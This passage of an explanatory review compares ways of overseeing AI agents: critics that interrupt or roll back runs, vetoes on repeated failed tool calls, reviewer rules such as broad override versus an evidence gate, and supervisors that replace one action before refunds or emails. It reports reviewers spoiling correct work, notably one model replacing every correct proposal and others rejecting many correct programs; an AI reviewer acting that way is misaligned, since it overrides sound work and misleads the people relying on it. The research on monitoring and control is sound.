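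The recoveries began similarly. When asked which show a presenter was best known for, Qwen first guessed *Saturday Night Live*. After the critic interrupted, it searched and found the right answer, *The Late Late Show*. In these examples, the interruption makes the agent research a question it would otherwise have answered from memory. That helps when its memory is wrong, but the critic also interrupted many answers that were right.

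### When interrupting is worthwhile

An intervention has a positive net effect if

p × r > (1 − p) × d

Adding p × d to both sides gives p × (r + d) > d, so the agent's failure rate p must be above

p* = d / (r + d)

This generalizes the break-even calculation for the two invented refund agents. If an intervention never recovers anything, p* is 100%, and the intervention can't raise the success rate no matter how often the agent fails.

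On HotPotQA, the rates in the table above give a p* of about 49% for Qwen, 36% for GLM and 81% for MiniMax. The agents failed on 43%, 30% and 36% of the questions, respectively, so all three failure rates were below their thresholds.

Vasudev and colleagues recommend estimating p, r and d in a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks, and deploying the critic only if p exceeds p* by a safety margin. In their 50-task pilot with Qwen on ALFWorld, the agent's failure rate p was about 89%, r was about 12% and d was about 56%. The threshold p* was therefore 0.56 / (0.12 + 0.56), or 82%. Since p was above this threshold, the predicted net effect was a gain of 4.7 points (0.893 × 0.12 − 0.107 × 0.56).

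The paper attributes the ALFWorld gains to a d/r below 1, but the pilot's rates give a d/r of 4.7. Recovered runs did outnumber disrupted ones, because the agent had about eight times as many failures to recover as successes to lose. The error affects the paper's advice to prefer choosing between finished runs whenever d/r is above 1. Following that rule would have counted against the critic in the one pilot where the paper recommends it.

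In the pilot itself, p is above p* exactly when more tasks succeeded with the critic than without it, so the threshold adds nothing to a plain count. The formula becomes useful when r and d are applied to tasks with a different failure rate. Here it correctly predicted a gain but greatly overestimated its size. Qwen failed 94.2% of the full set of 202 chores, so the pilot's rates predict a gain of about 8 points. Rollback gained 2.1 points with raw probabilities and 1.1 with calibrated ones.

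The pilot was also too small to establish whether the critic raised or lowered the success rate. Its percentages fit 150 runs, three for each task, of which 16 succeeded without the critic. The critic would then have disrupted 9 of those 16 successes and recovered 16 of the 134 failures. Even if recoveries and disruptions were equally likely, a split at least as favourable as 16 to 9 would occur about 11% of the time. A developer who ran the 50 tasks only once would have about five successes from which to estimate d, so the result of each one would move the estimate by 20 percentage points.

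A pilot of this size is much better at detecting a large loss than a small gain. With MiniMax on HotPotQA, 50 tasks would produce about 15 disruptions and two recoveries, a difference too large to attribute to chance. That alone makes a pilot worth running for each new model, since d ranged from 9% to 47% under the same critic. But a small gain in a pilot is weak evidence that the critic will help.

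### Changing the critic, the trigger and the message

A larger critic didn't predict better. With the same training settings, a critic with 14 billion parameters scored an AUROC of 0.905, and the best of four versions reached 0.927, below the small critic's 0.936. Vasudev and colleagues think the variety of the training data limited performance. They never let the larger critic interrupt an agent, so a much stronger critic could still cause less disruption.

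Changing the trigger didn't help Qwen on HotPotQA either. With thresholds from 40% to 90%, rollback gave success rates between 43% and 54%, all below the 57% without a critic. Interrupting at random, as often as the critic did, gave 49%. Using the critic gave 51% at its usual threshold and 54% at its best one, so its predictions added perhaps two to five points over random timing. This estimate is uncertain because the usual threshold gave 54.7% in the main experiment.

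Allowing interruptions only after step 5 should prevent the harm if all of it comes from the first two steps. This rule gave 53%, four points below the result without a critic, though a gap this small may again be chance. On ALFWorld, waiting removed the benefit. Qwen scored 4.3% with late rollbacks and 5.8% both with late warnings and without a critic. So a delay that avoids early disruptions isn't necessarily safe, since it may also prevent recoveries.

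Vasudev and colleagues replaced the standard warning with a short explanation of what might be wrong, written by the agent's own model, and this had opposite effects on two agents. Qwen's success rate on HotPotQA rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below its 57.0% without a critic, while MiniMax's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%. The template for the new message also began with "STOP" and gave a predicted probability of failure, so its tone may have mattered as much as the explanation.

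Perfect prediction would have added only 4 to 8 points on HotPotQA, while always choosing the better of two finished runs would have added 7 to 11. Choosing between finished runs has the advantage that it can't disrupt them, but it requires recognising the better one. When Vasudev and colleagues used the critic to choose between runs with different outcomes, it picked the successful run in 7 of 11 cases for GLM and 2 of 8 for Qwen. These samples are very small, but they give no reason to think that this critic could achieve the gain.

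### Rollbacks that depend on a diagnosis

The critic in these experiments gave the agent little more than a prediction. Other critics are designed to identify a specific problem before interrupting, and they get better results.

*Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a monitor that checks for visible faults such as invalid actions, loops and claims that don't match what the agent has observed. For an invalid action, the monitor prompts the agent for a valid replacement. For other faults, it gives the agent a diagnosis and up to five lessons from earlier recoveries. To test this guidance, the researchers copied 200 runs just before the monitor was due to give it, then continued one copy with it and one without. The guided copy scored higher in 74 pairs, lower in 25 and the same in 101.

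By the monitor's own classification, the agent got past the fault in 60.5% of the copies that received guidance and 33.5% of those that did not. Crediting the guidance with every recovery that follows an intervention would therefore overstate its effect.

Deciding whether to interrupt mattered far more here than in the experiments by Vasudev and colleagues. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, the full system raised the average reward from 0.170 to 0.468. When the system didn't check whether the agent needed help, the average reward was 0.136, lower than with no intervention. Most of these results come from Qwen3.5-9B. The system also beat the competing methods with the larger GPT-OSS-120B, but two models are too few to show how widely its effects vary.

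Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, compared two kinds of rollback on three models. GA-Rollback, an earlier method, returns the agent to a previous state when it detects an error. In their own method, a reviewer model first decides whether the agent should go back and how far. The harness then restores that state but keeps notes on what the agent learned from the abandoned attempt. These are the success rates on ALFWorld:

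| Model | No rollback | GA-Rollback | Rollback with notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 67.2% | 77.6% | 81.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.8% | 62.7% | 94.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 96.3% | 89.6% | 99.3% |

GA-Rollback raised the weakest model's score by 10 points but lowered DeepSeek's by 23 and Qwen3.8-27B's by 7. The threshold partly predicts this, since stronger models have fewer failures to recover. But DeepSeek lost more than Qwen3.8-27B even though it had more failures to recover. To cause that loss, GA-Rollback must have disrupted at least 27% of DeepSeek's successes. It disrupted at most 11% of Qwen3.8-27B's, even if it recovered every failure. So the disruption rate differed between models here too. Detection errors may also have differed, since each model served as its own overseer.

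These agents did far better on ALFWorld than those of Vasudev and colleagues, which completed only 6% to 16% of the chores. The failure rate, p, depends on the model and harness as well as the tasks, so a developer can't look up p for a benchmark and compare it with p*.

The method with notes helped all three models. Yu and colleagues tested its parts separately with DeepSeek on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments. The success rate was 67.9% with no intervention, 69.4% with rollback alone, 70.5% with notes alone and 76.8% with both. The full method rolled back about once per task, compared with three times for GA-Rollback.

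A developer could also stop a failing run instead of trying to repair it. *Learn then Bet* (2026) shows how to train a monitor with guaranteed limits on its rates of false alarms and missed failures. With a programming agent based on Ministral 3 8B, the monitor saved 34% of the tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) and raised the share of correct outputs from 18.3% to 21.6%, with a false-alarm rate of 13.6%. The saving suggests that the monitor ends runs early. If so, d is the false-alarm rate, and limiting false alarms also limits disruption. A rollback or a warning has no such guarantee, because its effect depends on what the agent does next.

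### Blocking a call that has already failed

Even when there is no doubt that an action has failed, the agent may not make good use of that information. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) studied six small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. When an agent's call to a software tool fails, the harness usually leaves the call in the transcript and adds the error message. Gumaan measured how likely each model was to write the same call before and after the failed call and error message were in the transcript. Out of four possible calls, the average probability of the failed one rose from 6% to 54%.

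The models were mostly copying the text of the failed call. When Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement, most of the effect remained, and the presence of the call's text accounted for 83% of it. The tendency to repeat a failed call varied a lot between models. After a failure, the identical call was the most likely output in 43% of cases for SmolLM2-135M, 27% for SmolLM2-1.7B, 3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 0% for Llama-3.2-1B.

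Gumaan then let Qwen2.5-0.5B work freely on 24 simulated office tasks with different harnesses.

| What the harness did after a failed call | Tasks solved | Failed calls that repeated an earlier one |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the call and the error message | 42% | 31% |
| Also told the model not to repeat failed calls | 58% | 24% |
| Blocked the exact call | 42% | 8% |
| Replaced the call with a description of the failure | 33% | 16% |
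| Deleted the failed attempt | 33% | 80% |

A veto that blocks exact repeats of a failed call is never wrong about whether the call failed before. It cut repetition sharply but did not increase the number of tasks solved. Sometimes the model produced a near-copy of the blocked call. In one task, it tried to save a converted distance to a file and, without the veto, made the same faulty call five times. With the veto, it kept the call and added pieces of the error message as an extra argument. Gumaan also counted repeats after standardising the order of the arguments and found the same 8%, so simple reordering was not common. But that count would treat a call with an extra argument as new, so it probably missed some near-copies.

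Deleting the failed attempt led to the most repetition. The model always chose its most likely output, so it tended to make the same call again when the harness restored the earlier transcript. A rollback that restores everything can have the same problem, although random sampling makes an exact repeat less likely. Gumaan concludes that the transcript has to change after a failure, but not by including the failed call. The notes that Yu and colleagues keep after a rollback change the transcript, and they can describe the failure without quoting the failed call.

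## A reviewer with the power to replace a decision

After a veto or a rollback, the agent still has to find a better action, and it may fail. A reviewer that can substitute its own choice avoids this problem, but then its mistakes take effect too. Ali tested two models under both the broad and the narrow rule for making a review binding. The narrow rule protected correct proposals, but whether this led to more right decisions overall depended on the model, the tasks and the share of proposals that were already right.

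### Two rules for the same review

The reviewers were Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B, two open-weight models (their developers publish the trained parameters) small enough to run locally. Each task presents the model with a table of seven options. Some may break a protected constraint, and one of the permissible options is the best. In 96 spatial tasks, the options are policies at different distances from what several invented parties want. A policy is permissible if one protected distance is within a set limit, and the best permissible policy has the smallest overall weighted distance. In another 96 tasks, the model chooses a portfolio under different constraints, and the goal is to maximize the objective rather than minimize it.

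Under the broad rule, which Ali calls broad override, any readable recommendation is binding. The narrow rule, the evidence gate, also requires a checked record of a violation and a permissible replacement. The reviewer has to reproduce the relevant figures accurately, so the gate can block a good repair because of an error in the record.

A proposal is correct if it is the best permissible option, violating if it breaks the constraint, and suboptimal if it is permissible but not the best. The rules alone determine the direction of the gate's effect for each kind of proposal.

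| Proposal | Effect of the gate on reaching the best option, compared with broad override | Effect on reaching a permissible option |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | None or positive | None or positive |
| Violating | None or negative | None or negative |
| Suboptimal | None or negative | None or positive |

A correct proposal breaks no constraint, so no valid record against it can exist and the gate always leaves it in place. Broad override can at best do the same. When a proposal violates a constraint, the gate can only block repairs that broad override would allow. When a proposal is suboptimal but breaks no constraint, the gate blocks every change, good or bad. The experiment therefore couldn't have shown the gate spoiling a correct proposal, only how often broad override does so and how many improvements the gate blocks.

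### Results on the spatial tasks

In an early version of the spatial tasks, only one option was permissible, so a reviewer that found a permissible option had also found the best one. Each model reviewed 96 correct and 96 violating proposals.

| | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Right decisions under broad override | 93.75% | 96.35% |
| Right decisions under the gate | 96.88% | 98.96% |
| Correct proposals saved by the gate | 8 | 5 |
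| Repairs blocked by the gate | 2 | 0 |

The gate improved both models' performance by about three percentage points, although Qwen's 95% confidence interval ran from zero to 6.25 points. Both reviewers were good at this task. Even under broad override, they made only 8% and 5% of the correct proposals incorrect.

They did far worse when several options were permissible and they had to find the best. Ali gave each model 288 proposals, 96 of each kind. Under broad override, only 23 decisions ended at the best option with Qwen and 24 with Mistral. Accepting every proposal would have given 96. So Qwen must have replaced at least 73 of the 96 correct proposals with worse options, and Mistral at least 72. Yet 99% of Mistral's decisions were permissible. It could evidently check a constraint but not rank the options that satisfied it, so a developer who counted only violations would have overrated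 it as a reviewer.

One possible explanation was that the response format had no field for the overall objective. Adding one lowered Qwen's count of best decisions from 23 to 17 and raised Mistral's from 24 to 34. But 38 of Mistral's 288 responses in the longer format were unreadable. If the harness keeps the original proposal when it can't read the review, some of Mistral's gain may come from correct proposals that were kept because the review was unreadable. That would also help explain why the share of violations Mistral repaired fell from 100% to 85%.

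Ali had prepared all these proposals. In another test, each model reviewed proposals it had made itself for the 96 spatial tasks.

| | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Correct proposals | 8 | 4 |
| Violating proposals | 14 | 3 |
| Suboptimal proposals | 74 | 89 |
| Effect of the gate on best decisions | +6.3 points | −2.1 points |
| Effect of the gate on permissible decisions | +7.3 points | +1.0 point |

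Qwen makes the best decision on six more tasks with the gate than with broad override. The gate can do better only when the original proposal is correct, so broad override must have wrongly replaced at least six of Qwen's eight correct proposals. Mistral does worse with the gate by two tasks in one run, which is weak evidence that broad override is better for Mistral here. The sample has only four correct proposals, and running each model at temperature zero doesn't enlarge it.

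### How the better rule depends on the proposals

The portfolio tasks separate the two models more clearly. Let c, v and s be the shares of correct, violating and suboptimal proposals, which add up to 1. Three rates then determine the gate's effect on best decisions:

- k is the share of correct proposals that broad override spoils.
- b is the share of violating proposals that broad override replaces with the best option but the gate doesn't.
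- m is the share of suboptimal proposals that broad override replaces with the best option.

The difference between the two rules is

gate − broad override = c × k − v × b − s × m

With a third of the proposals in each state, this comes to +2.1 points for Qwen and −15.6 for Mistral. So with the same reviews, the gate works better for one model and broad override works better for the other.

If no proposal violates a constraint, v is zero and s is 1 − c. The gate then wins when c × k > (1 − c) × m, which means that the share of correct proposals has to exceed

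c* = m / (k + m)

On the portfolio tasks, broad override is better when the share of correct proposals is below a threshold, c*, and the gate is better above it. The threshold is 46.2% for Qwen and 68.3% for Mistral, so if 60% of the proposals are correct and the rest are suboptimal, the gate is better for Qwen and broad override is better for Mistral.

The equal-thirds results and the thresholds also indicate why the models differ. If the gate blocked no repair that would have reached the best option, so that b is zero, they imply these rates:

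| Portfolio tasks, assuming b = 0 | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Correct proposals spoiled by broad override (k) | 43.8% | 40.6% |
| Suboptimal proposals replaced with the best option (m) | 37.5% | 87.5% |
| Gate's effect with equal thirds, (k − m) / 3 | +2.1 points | −15.6 points |
| Threshold, m / (k + m) | 46.2% | 68.3% |

On these figures, the two reviewers do about the same damage to correct proposals, but Mistral is much better at improving suboptimal ones. The gate costs more with Mistral because it blocks a more useful reviewer. (If b were above zero, the same results would imply higher k and m for Qwen and lower ones for Mistral, so the gap in m would be smaller.)

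The threshold also depends on the tasks. In the spatial tasks with several permissible options, the reviewers found the best option so rarely that c* can't have been above about 20% for either model. A developer who measured Mistral's threshold on those tasks would choose the gate when 50% of proposals are correct, which would be the wrong choice for the portfolio tasks.

With an accurate checker, the rule protects correct proposals whatever the reviewer recommends, so this protection carries over from one model to another. A net gain measured with one model can't be assumed for another, because k, b and m have to be measured again for each reviewer and type of task, and the mix of proposals depends on the agent that makes them.

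Ali notes that the gate can be preferable even when it yields fewer best decisions, if violations are very harmful. On Mistral's own proposals, for example, the gate lost two best decisions but prevented one violation.

### Retain, replace or escalate

A reviewer under broad override could already recommend keeping the proposal, but the response format didn't prompt it to consider that. So Ali ran a new test in which the reviewer had to choose explicitly between keeping the proposal, replacing it and escalating it. Each model reviewed 144 proposals, 48 of each kind.

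| | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Correct proposals retained | 48 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Suboptimal proposals replaced with the best option | 0 of 48 | 30 of 48 |

Qwen no longer spoiled any correct proposals, but it did not improve any suboptimal ones and left many violations unrepaired. Mistral improved most of the suboptimal proposals but replaced every correct one. If its replacements were binding, 30 of these 96 permissible proposals would end at the best option, compared with 48 without review.

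Oddly, Mistral chose the best option in 62.5% of cases when the proposal was something else, but never when the proposal was already the best. It seems to have treated the request for a review as an instruction to change something. Later experiments on agents told to correct finished work test this tendency directly.

The new menu also changes how useful the gate is. For Qwen, both k and m are now zero, so the gate has nothing to protect among permissible proposals and can only block repairs of violations. For Mistral, k is 100% and m is 62.5%, so the gate helps whenever more than 38.5% of the permissible proposals are correct. A developer who tested the menu only on Qwen might reasonably remove the gate, then lose every correct proposal after switching to Mistral.

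Readiness to intervene seems to depend on how the choice is put to the model, so Qwen models can't be assumed to be more cautious than Mistral models in general. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) had eight models make predictions, such as whether a lender would approve a loan, and then choose between acting on the prediction and escalating it to a human. They told the models how accurate such predictions were, and estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. This was about 56% for Qwen3.5-9B and 85% for Mistral Small 24B, so Mistral was more willing to hand over a decision here. Size didn't explain the differences either, and a much larger Qwen3.5 model had a threshold of 81%. These Qwen models are from a later generation than Ali's, which limits the comparison.

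Qwen3-8B's behaviour may also depend on whether it can reason before answering. Ali turned off its hidden reasoning after a failed run in which every response reached the 160-token limit before giving an answer. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that reasoning alone didn't improve Qwen3.5-9B's choices between acting and escalating, and that telling it an error was four times as bad as an escalation barely helped. Combining the two raised the share of choices that minimised expected loss from 62% to 79%. The same combination might make Qwen3-8B more willing to replace a bad proposal, but Ali didn't test it.

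### Stronger reviewers and other kinds of proposal

Two small models can show that a result fails to generalize, but they can't show how often it does. Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, tested 12 reviewers, many of them newer or larger, on 114 pairs of hardware designs written in the language Verilog. One design in each pair was correct and the other had a bug. The reviewer saw one design at a time and had to accept or reject it without running it. These are five of the reviewers:

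| Reviewer | Correct designs rejected | Buggy designs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.8% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.3% | 0.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.9% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% | 1.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41.2% | 26.3% |

These reviewers didn't replace anything, but a reviewer that replaces only what it rejects can spoil only the correct proposals it rejects. For Claude Haiku 5.5, k would then be at most 1.8%. If it also improved 20% of suboptimal proposals, the gate would be better only when more than about 92% of the permissible proposals were correct. Broad override looks much more attractive with a reviewer this accurate than it did in Ali's experiments, though with GPT-4.1 the gate could still prevent a lot of damage.

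The format of the review also mattered. Mahmud asked reviewers to trace the logic step by step and to write the reason before the verdict. This raised accuracy by 11 to 16 points for three of the models that normally gave short answers, mostly because they rejected fewer correct designs. Reviewers that already reasoned at length changed little. The instruction to trace the logic didn't help if the verdict still came first, so a developer who puts the verdict field before the reason field could lose most of the benefit.

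When most proposals are right, even a fairly good reviewer can do harm. *UserHarness* (Qian, Liu and Ji, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about what characters in a story know and want. The system tracks what each character has seen and derives an answer, and a model then audits the derivation. With limits on the model's role, average accuracy was 92% to 96% across five sets of questions. When the researchers let the model replace any answer it judged wrong, average accuracy fell for every model they tested. A high share of the derivations the models rejected were correct, and stronger models weren't reliably better at auditing.

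Making the verdict advisory also limits a reviewer's power. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, Tanveer (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solve 100 olympiad maths problems and gave the same solutions to three reviewers. After a rejection, Gemini received the criticism and could keep or change its answer.

| Reviewer | Correct answers rejected | Correct answers spoiled | Wrong answers repaired | Final score |
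|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite itself | 18 of 52 | 3 | 9 | 58 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1 of 52 | 0 | 12 | 64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 of 52 | 0 | 0 | 52 |

When Gemini reviewed its own work, the review rejected 18 correct answers. Gemini changed 3 of them, and all 3 became wrong. If it had changed all 18 and every one had become wrong, its score would have fallen to 43, nine points below the result without review. It avoided this because it was free to ignore the verdict. It kept 15 of the 18 correct answers that the review rejected but only 9 of the 41 wrong ones, so its resistance to criticism worked as a rough filter, even without a formal record of an error. Such a filter would have made almost no difference for gpt-oss-20b.

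### What the gate can check

The gate protects correct proposals only as reliably as its program checks the record. In Ali's tables, the program has every constraint and every figure, so it can recognise violations without a language model. The reviewer's contribution is to supply the replacement. Ali also ran a mechanical rule that replaced every violating proposal with the best permissible option, but this works only where somebody already knows the best option, as the author of an invented task does.

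Code review is a more realistic test, because running a program can provide evidence even when nobody has a complete list of its errors. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked five models whether code met its written requirements. A model that rejected the code also had to supply a fix. A filter then ran both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests written by GPT-4o. It reversed the rejection if the fix changed nothing or broke working code, and upheld it if only the fix passed. The table gives the share of correct programs that each reviewer rejected on two sets of programming tasks.

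| Reviewer | HumanEval, before → after | MBPP, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.7% → 23.2% | 88.7% → 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.0% → 5.8% | 30.1% → 10.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.0% → 8.7% | 61.2% → 27.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.3% → 27.4% | 90.8% → 23.6% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 50.0% → 16.5% | 74.1% → 43.5% |

The filter reduced false alarms by 19 to 67 points for all five reviewers, including a later version of Ali's Mistral model, and the share of buggy programs they accepted never rose by more than 2.5 points. This is good reason to think that requiring evidence reduces false alarms across models, though many correct programs were still rejected. Jin and Chen's filter lets a rejection stand if both versions fail the tests and further rounds of review don't settle the matter, whereas Ali's gate keeps the original proposal unless the reviewer proves its case. The filter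 can therefore leave a correct program rejected if the tests are stricter than the written requirement.

Better evidence can remove most of these errors. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) gave six reviewers of coding agents the results of official tests. Five of them caught more defects and rejected less correct work than they had with structured notes on the agent's run. GPT-4.1 caught 69% of defects and rejected 62% of correct work with the notes, but made neither kind of error with the test results. The paper treats this as an upper bound, since a reviewer in ordinary use wouldn't have the official tests.

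Many rules can't be checked by a program. A program can check whether a loan exceeds a limit, but deciding whether an explanation to the applicant was fair may take judgement. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) asked language models which of 73 rules from a credit agent in commercial use a program could enforce; 24 of the rules required judgement. Every model tended to overstate what a program could check, although with only 24 such rules the size of the error is uncertain.

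If the checker leaves out a rule, a proposal that breaks that rule looks permissible, and the gate gives the reviewer no way to overrule it. Ali suggests, but didn't test, a mixed design in which the reviewer can replace a decision on its own when it proves a violation, and sends any other improvement to a vote, a human or a check that uses more resources. This would still protect correct proposals and allow Mistral's better suggestions to be adopted, but its unnecessary suggestions would also need extra checks.

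## A supervisor that may replace one action before it takes effect

Ali's reviewers replaced a finished decision. When an overseer instead replaces one action partway through a task, the result also depends on what the agent does next. For *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis gave five overseers, which they call supervisors, the chance to do this on the same 87 recorded runs. All five intervened on nearly every run that was heading for failure, but the best raised the success rate on those runs by 45.5 points and the weakest by 30.6. The weakest, GPT-6.1 Sol, had done much better when it diagnosed the same failures after they had happened.

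### The back office and its checkpoints

The agents work in a simulated back office for an online shop, with orders, refunds, support tickets, internal documents and stock in three warehouses. In a typical task, a customer asks for compensation for late deliveries. The agent has to find the current policy among outdated ones, deduct earlier refunds, avoid confusing the customer with someone of the same name, and read a memo that changes the promised delivery dates but has an uninformative title. A program compares the final state of the shop with the correct one, to the cent, so no model judges the result.

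Five actions count as irreversible: issuing a refund, cancelling an order, sending an email, adjusting stock and declaring the task complete. Before each one, the harness shows the supervisor the run so far and the pending action. The supervisor either lets the action proceed or replaces it with one of its own, and the agent then continues alone. The replacement is binding, and the supervisor gets only one per run. It can't use the replacement to advise the agent, because the harness deletes explanatory text, such as the reason for a refund, and shortens other text. A run has 17 such checkpoints on average.

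Of the 87 runs, 62 were heading for failure and 25 for success, and the supervisor wasn't told which. Canale and Soulis selected runs with stable outcomes. They kept a failure only if the agent failed at least two of three fresh attempts and succeeded at most 20% of the time when restarted from its first checkpoint. They kept a success only if the agent succeeded at least 80% of the time after a restart.

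### Replaying the agent's own action

An agent that failed once may succeed on a second try without any help. To avoid crediting the supervisor with such recoveries, Canale and Soulis score each intervention against a placebo:

1. The harness restores the shop to its exact state before the chosen step. It does this by repeating every earlier action and checking that each result matches the recording.
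2. It carries out the supervisor's replacement and lets the agent finish the task, five times over.
3. It restores the same state, carries out the agent's own original action, and again lets the agent finish five times.
4. It subtracts the success rate in step 3 from the success rate in step 2.

One run failed because of the agent's closing email to the customer. When Grok 4.7 diagnosed the run afterwards, it replaced that email. The agent then succeeded in all five continuations, compared with one of five with its own email, so the replacement scored +80. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed the amount of a refund one step earlier. None of its five continuations succeeded, compared with three of five under the placebo, so its change scored −60. Without the placebo, this change would have seemed to have no effect, when it actually made success less likely.

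To measure how often agents recover by themselves, Canale and Soulis also picked a random step in each of the 62 failed runs and replayed the agent's own action there. The agent succeeded in 27.7% of these continuations, probably because many random steps came before the mistake, so the agent had another chance to avoid it. Counting only successes would make an intervention that changed nothing appear to add 27.7 points. Subtracting the paired placebo brought the score to −0.6.

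The correction was smaller at the steps that models chose for their diagnoses, between about 2 and 12 points, but it still changed the models' ranking. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the fourth-highest raw success rate of 13 models but ranked ninth after the correction was subtracted.

Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, show how misleading repair counts can be without such a control. They allowed up to three new attempts at each of 536 failed runs by teams of agents. Asking the agents to reflect on their failed answer repaired 4.3% of the failures, and feedback from a critic repaired 3.7%. Simply starting again repaired 6.9%. They also reran 54 successful runs three times each, and 85 of the 162 attempts failed.

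Repeating each continuation matters most when judging a single intervention. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Agents' Last Doubt* that ranking actions by one continuation each can put them in the wrong order. Averages over many runs are steadier. When Canale and Soulis rescored the diagnoses with one continuation instead of five, models' average scores changed by a mean of only 3.2 points.

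### Five supervisors on the same runs

The net score averages the effects over all 87 runs and charges 5 points for each intervention. A run without an intervention scores zero.

| Supervisor | Failing runs with an intervention | Effect on failing runs | False alarms | Net score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | +45.5 | 2 of 25 | +29.1 (21 to 38) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | +43.5 | 3 of 25 | +27.5 (19 to 36) |
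| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | +35.5 | 1 of 25 | +21.7 (14 to 30) |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | +32.9 | 8 of 25 | +19.7 (12 to 28) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | +30.6 | 3 of 25 | +18.1 (11 to 26) |

For Gemini, the 62 failing runs contribute 62 × 45.5 = 2,821 points. Its effect of +0.8 on the 25 succeeding runs adds another 20. Dividing the total by all 87 runs gives 32.65 points per run. Gemini intervened 61 times, and the 5-point penalty for each intervention subtracts 61 × 5 / 87 = 3.51 points per run, leaving 29.1.

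The supervisors' catch rates are nearly identical, and the best supervisor has the lowest rate, so the differences between them come from which action each one replaced and what it substituted.

False alarms did almost no damage. The largest effect on successful runs was 0.8 percentage points, or one continuation in 125. In most cases, the supervisor replaced the agent's refund or email with its own, and the agent still completed the task. By contrast, the trained critic of Vasudev and colleagues disrupted nearly half of MiniMax's successes. The selection of runs probably explains some of this difference. Canale and Soulis started with 65 successful runs and dropped 24 because the agent succeeded less than 80% of the time after a restart. Those are the runs that an interruption seems most likely to disrupt.

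Intervention also scores higher here because 71% of the runs were heading for failure. If only 10% were, the effects on failing runs stayed the same, and false alarms did no harm beyond the 5-point penalty, Gemini's net score would be about 3.7. GPT-6 Luna raises more false alarms than GPT-6.1 Sol, so it would drop to 1.4, behind Sol at 2.0.

Comparing five supervisors in pairs takes ten tests. Even if the supervisors didn't differ, ten independent tests at the 5% level would have a 40% chance of producing at least one false difference. After Canale and Soulis corrected for this, three differences remained significant. Gemini scored higher than two of the bottom three supervisors, and DeepSeek scored higher than GPT-6.1 Sol. The differences between Gemini and DeepSeek and among the bottom three were not significant, so their order is uncertain.

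### Explaining a failure and preventing it

Developers might reasonably choose a supervisor by how well it explains past failures. Canale and Soulis tested this with what they call an autopsy, in which a model sees the whole failed run, knows that it failed, and may replace one action at any step. An autopsy is scored like live supervision, but without the 5-point deduction. Four of the five supervisors did both autopsies and live supervision on the same 62 failing runs.

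| Model | Autopsy | Live | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +45.2 | +30.6 | −14.5 (−23 to −5) |
| GPT-6 Luna | +37.1 | +32.9 | −4.2 (−14 to +6) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +47.1 | +45.5 | −1.6 (−10 to +7) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +32.3 | +35.5 | +3.2 (−8 to +14) |

Only GPT-6.1 Sol's gap is statistically significant (p = 0.002, or 0.010 after correction for the four comparisons). One significant gap among four models makes autopsy scores an unsafe basis for choosing a supervisor, but it doesn't show that such gaps are common.

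This comparison is more informative when scored by replay than by the usual method of checking whether a model names the step that an annotator marked as decisive. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that always naming the last step matched the label 96% of the time on one set of retail tasks. Under replay, the same shortcut lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's autopsy score from +45.2 to +28.1 when Canale and Soulis forced the model to replace the last action.

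The smaller choice of steps available to a live supervisor doesn't explain GPT-6.1 Sol's gap. In 90% of its autopsies, it chose a step where it could also have intervened live, and the replacements from those autopsies scored +48.2.

Canale and Soulis attribute the gap to early, indirect interventions. On failing runs, 81% of GPT-6.1 Sol's live interventions made the agent read something, such as a document or an order, instead of redoing the pending action, compared with 41% to 48% for the other supervisors. GPT-6.1 Sol also intervened earliest, on average about a third of the way through, and in 40% of the runs it acted before the step it identified in its own autopsy. After such an intervention, the agent still had to make the later decision itself and could repeat its mistake.

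In the autopsies, however, replacements that made the agent read something scored +41.1 across all 13 models, not far below the +46.5 for those that redid the faulty action. Replacements in the first quarter of a run scored +47.1, while those in the third quarter scored +26.8. These averages cover different runs, but they suggest that early, indirect help can work when the model knows which fact the agent missed. A live supervisor may not know that yet, and if it intervenes early, it can't correct a later mistake because it has only one replacement. GPT-6.1 Sol might therefore do better under a harness that allowed several interventions.

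Help given at the start of a run may also wear off. In *AgentTether*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents a written diagnosis at the start of 173 repeat attempts at customer-service tasks. By the fifth tool call, 71% of the runs had followed every instruction in the diagnosis so far, and by the thirteenth, about half had. When the researchers added corrections during the run, the share of failed banking tasks that the agent repaired rose by 12 percentage points.

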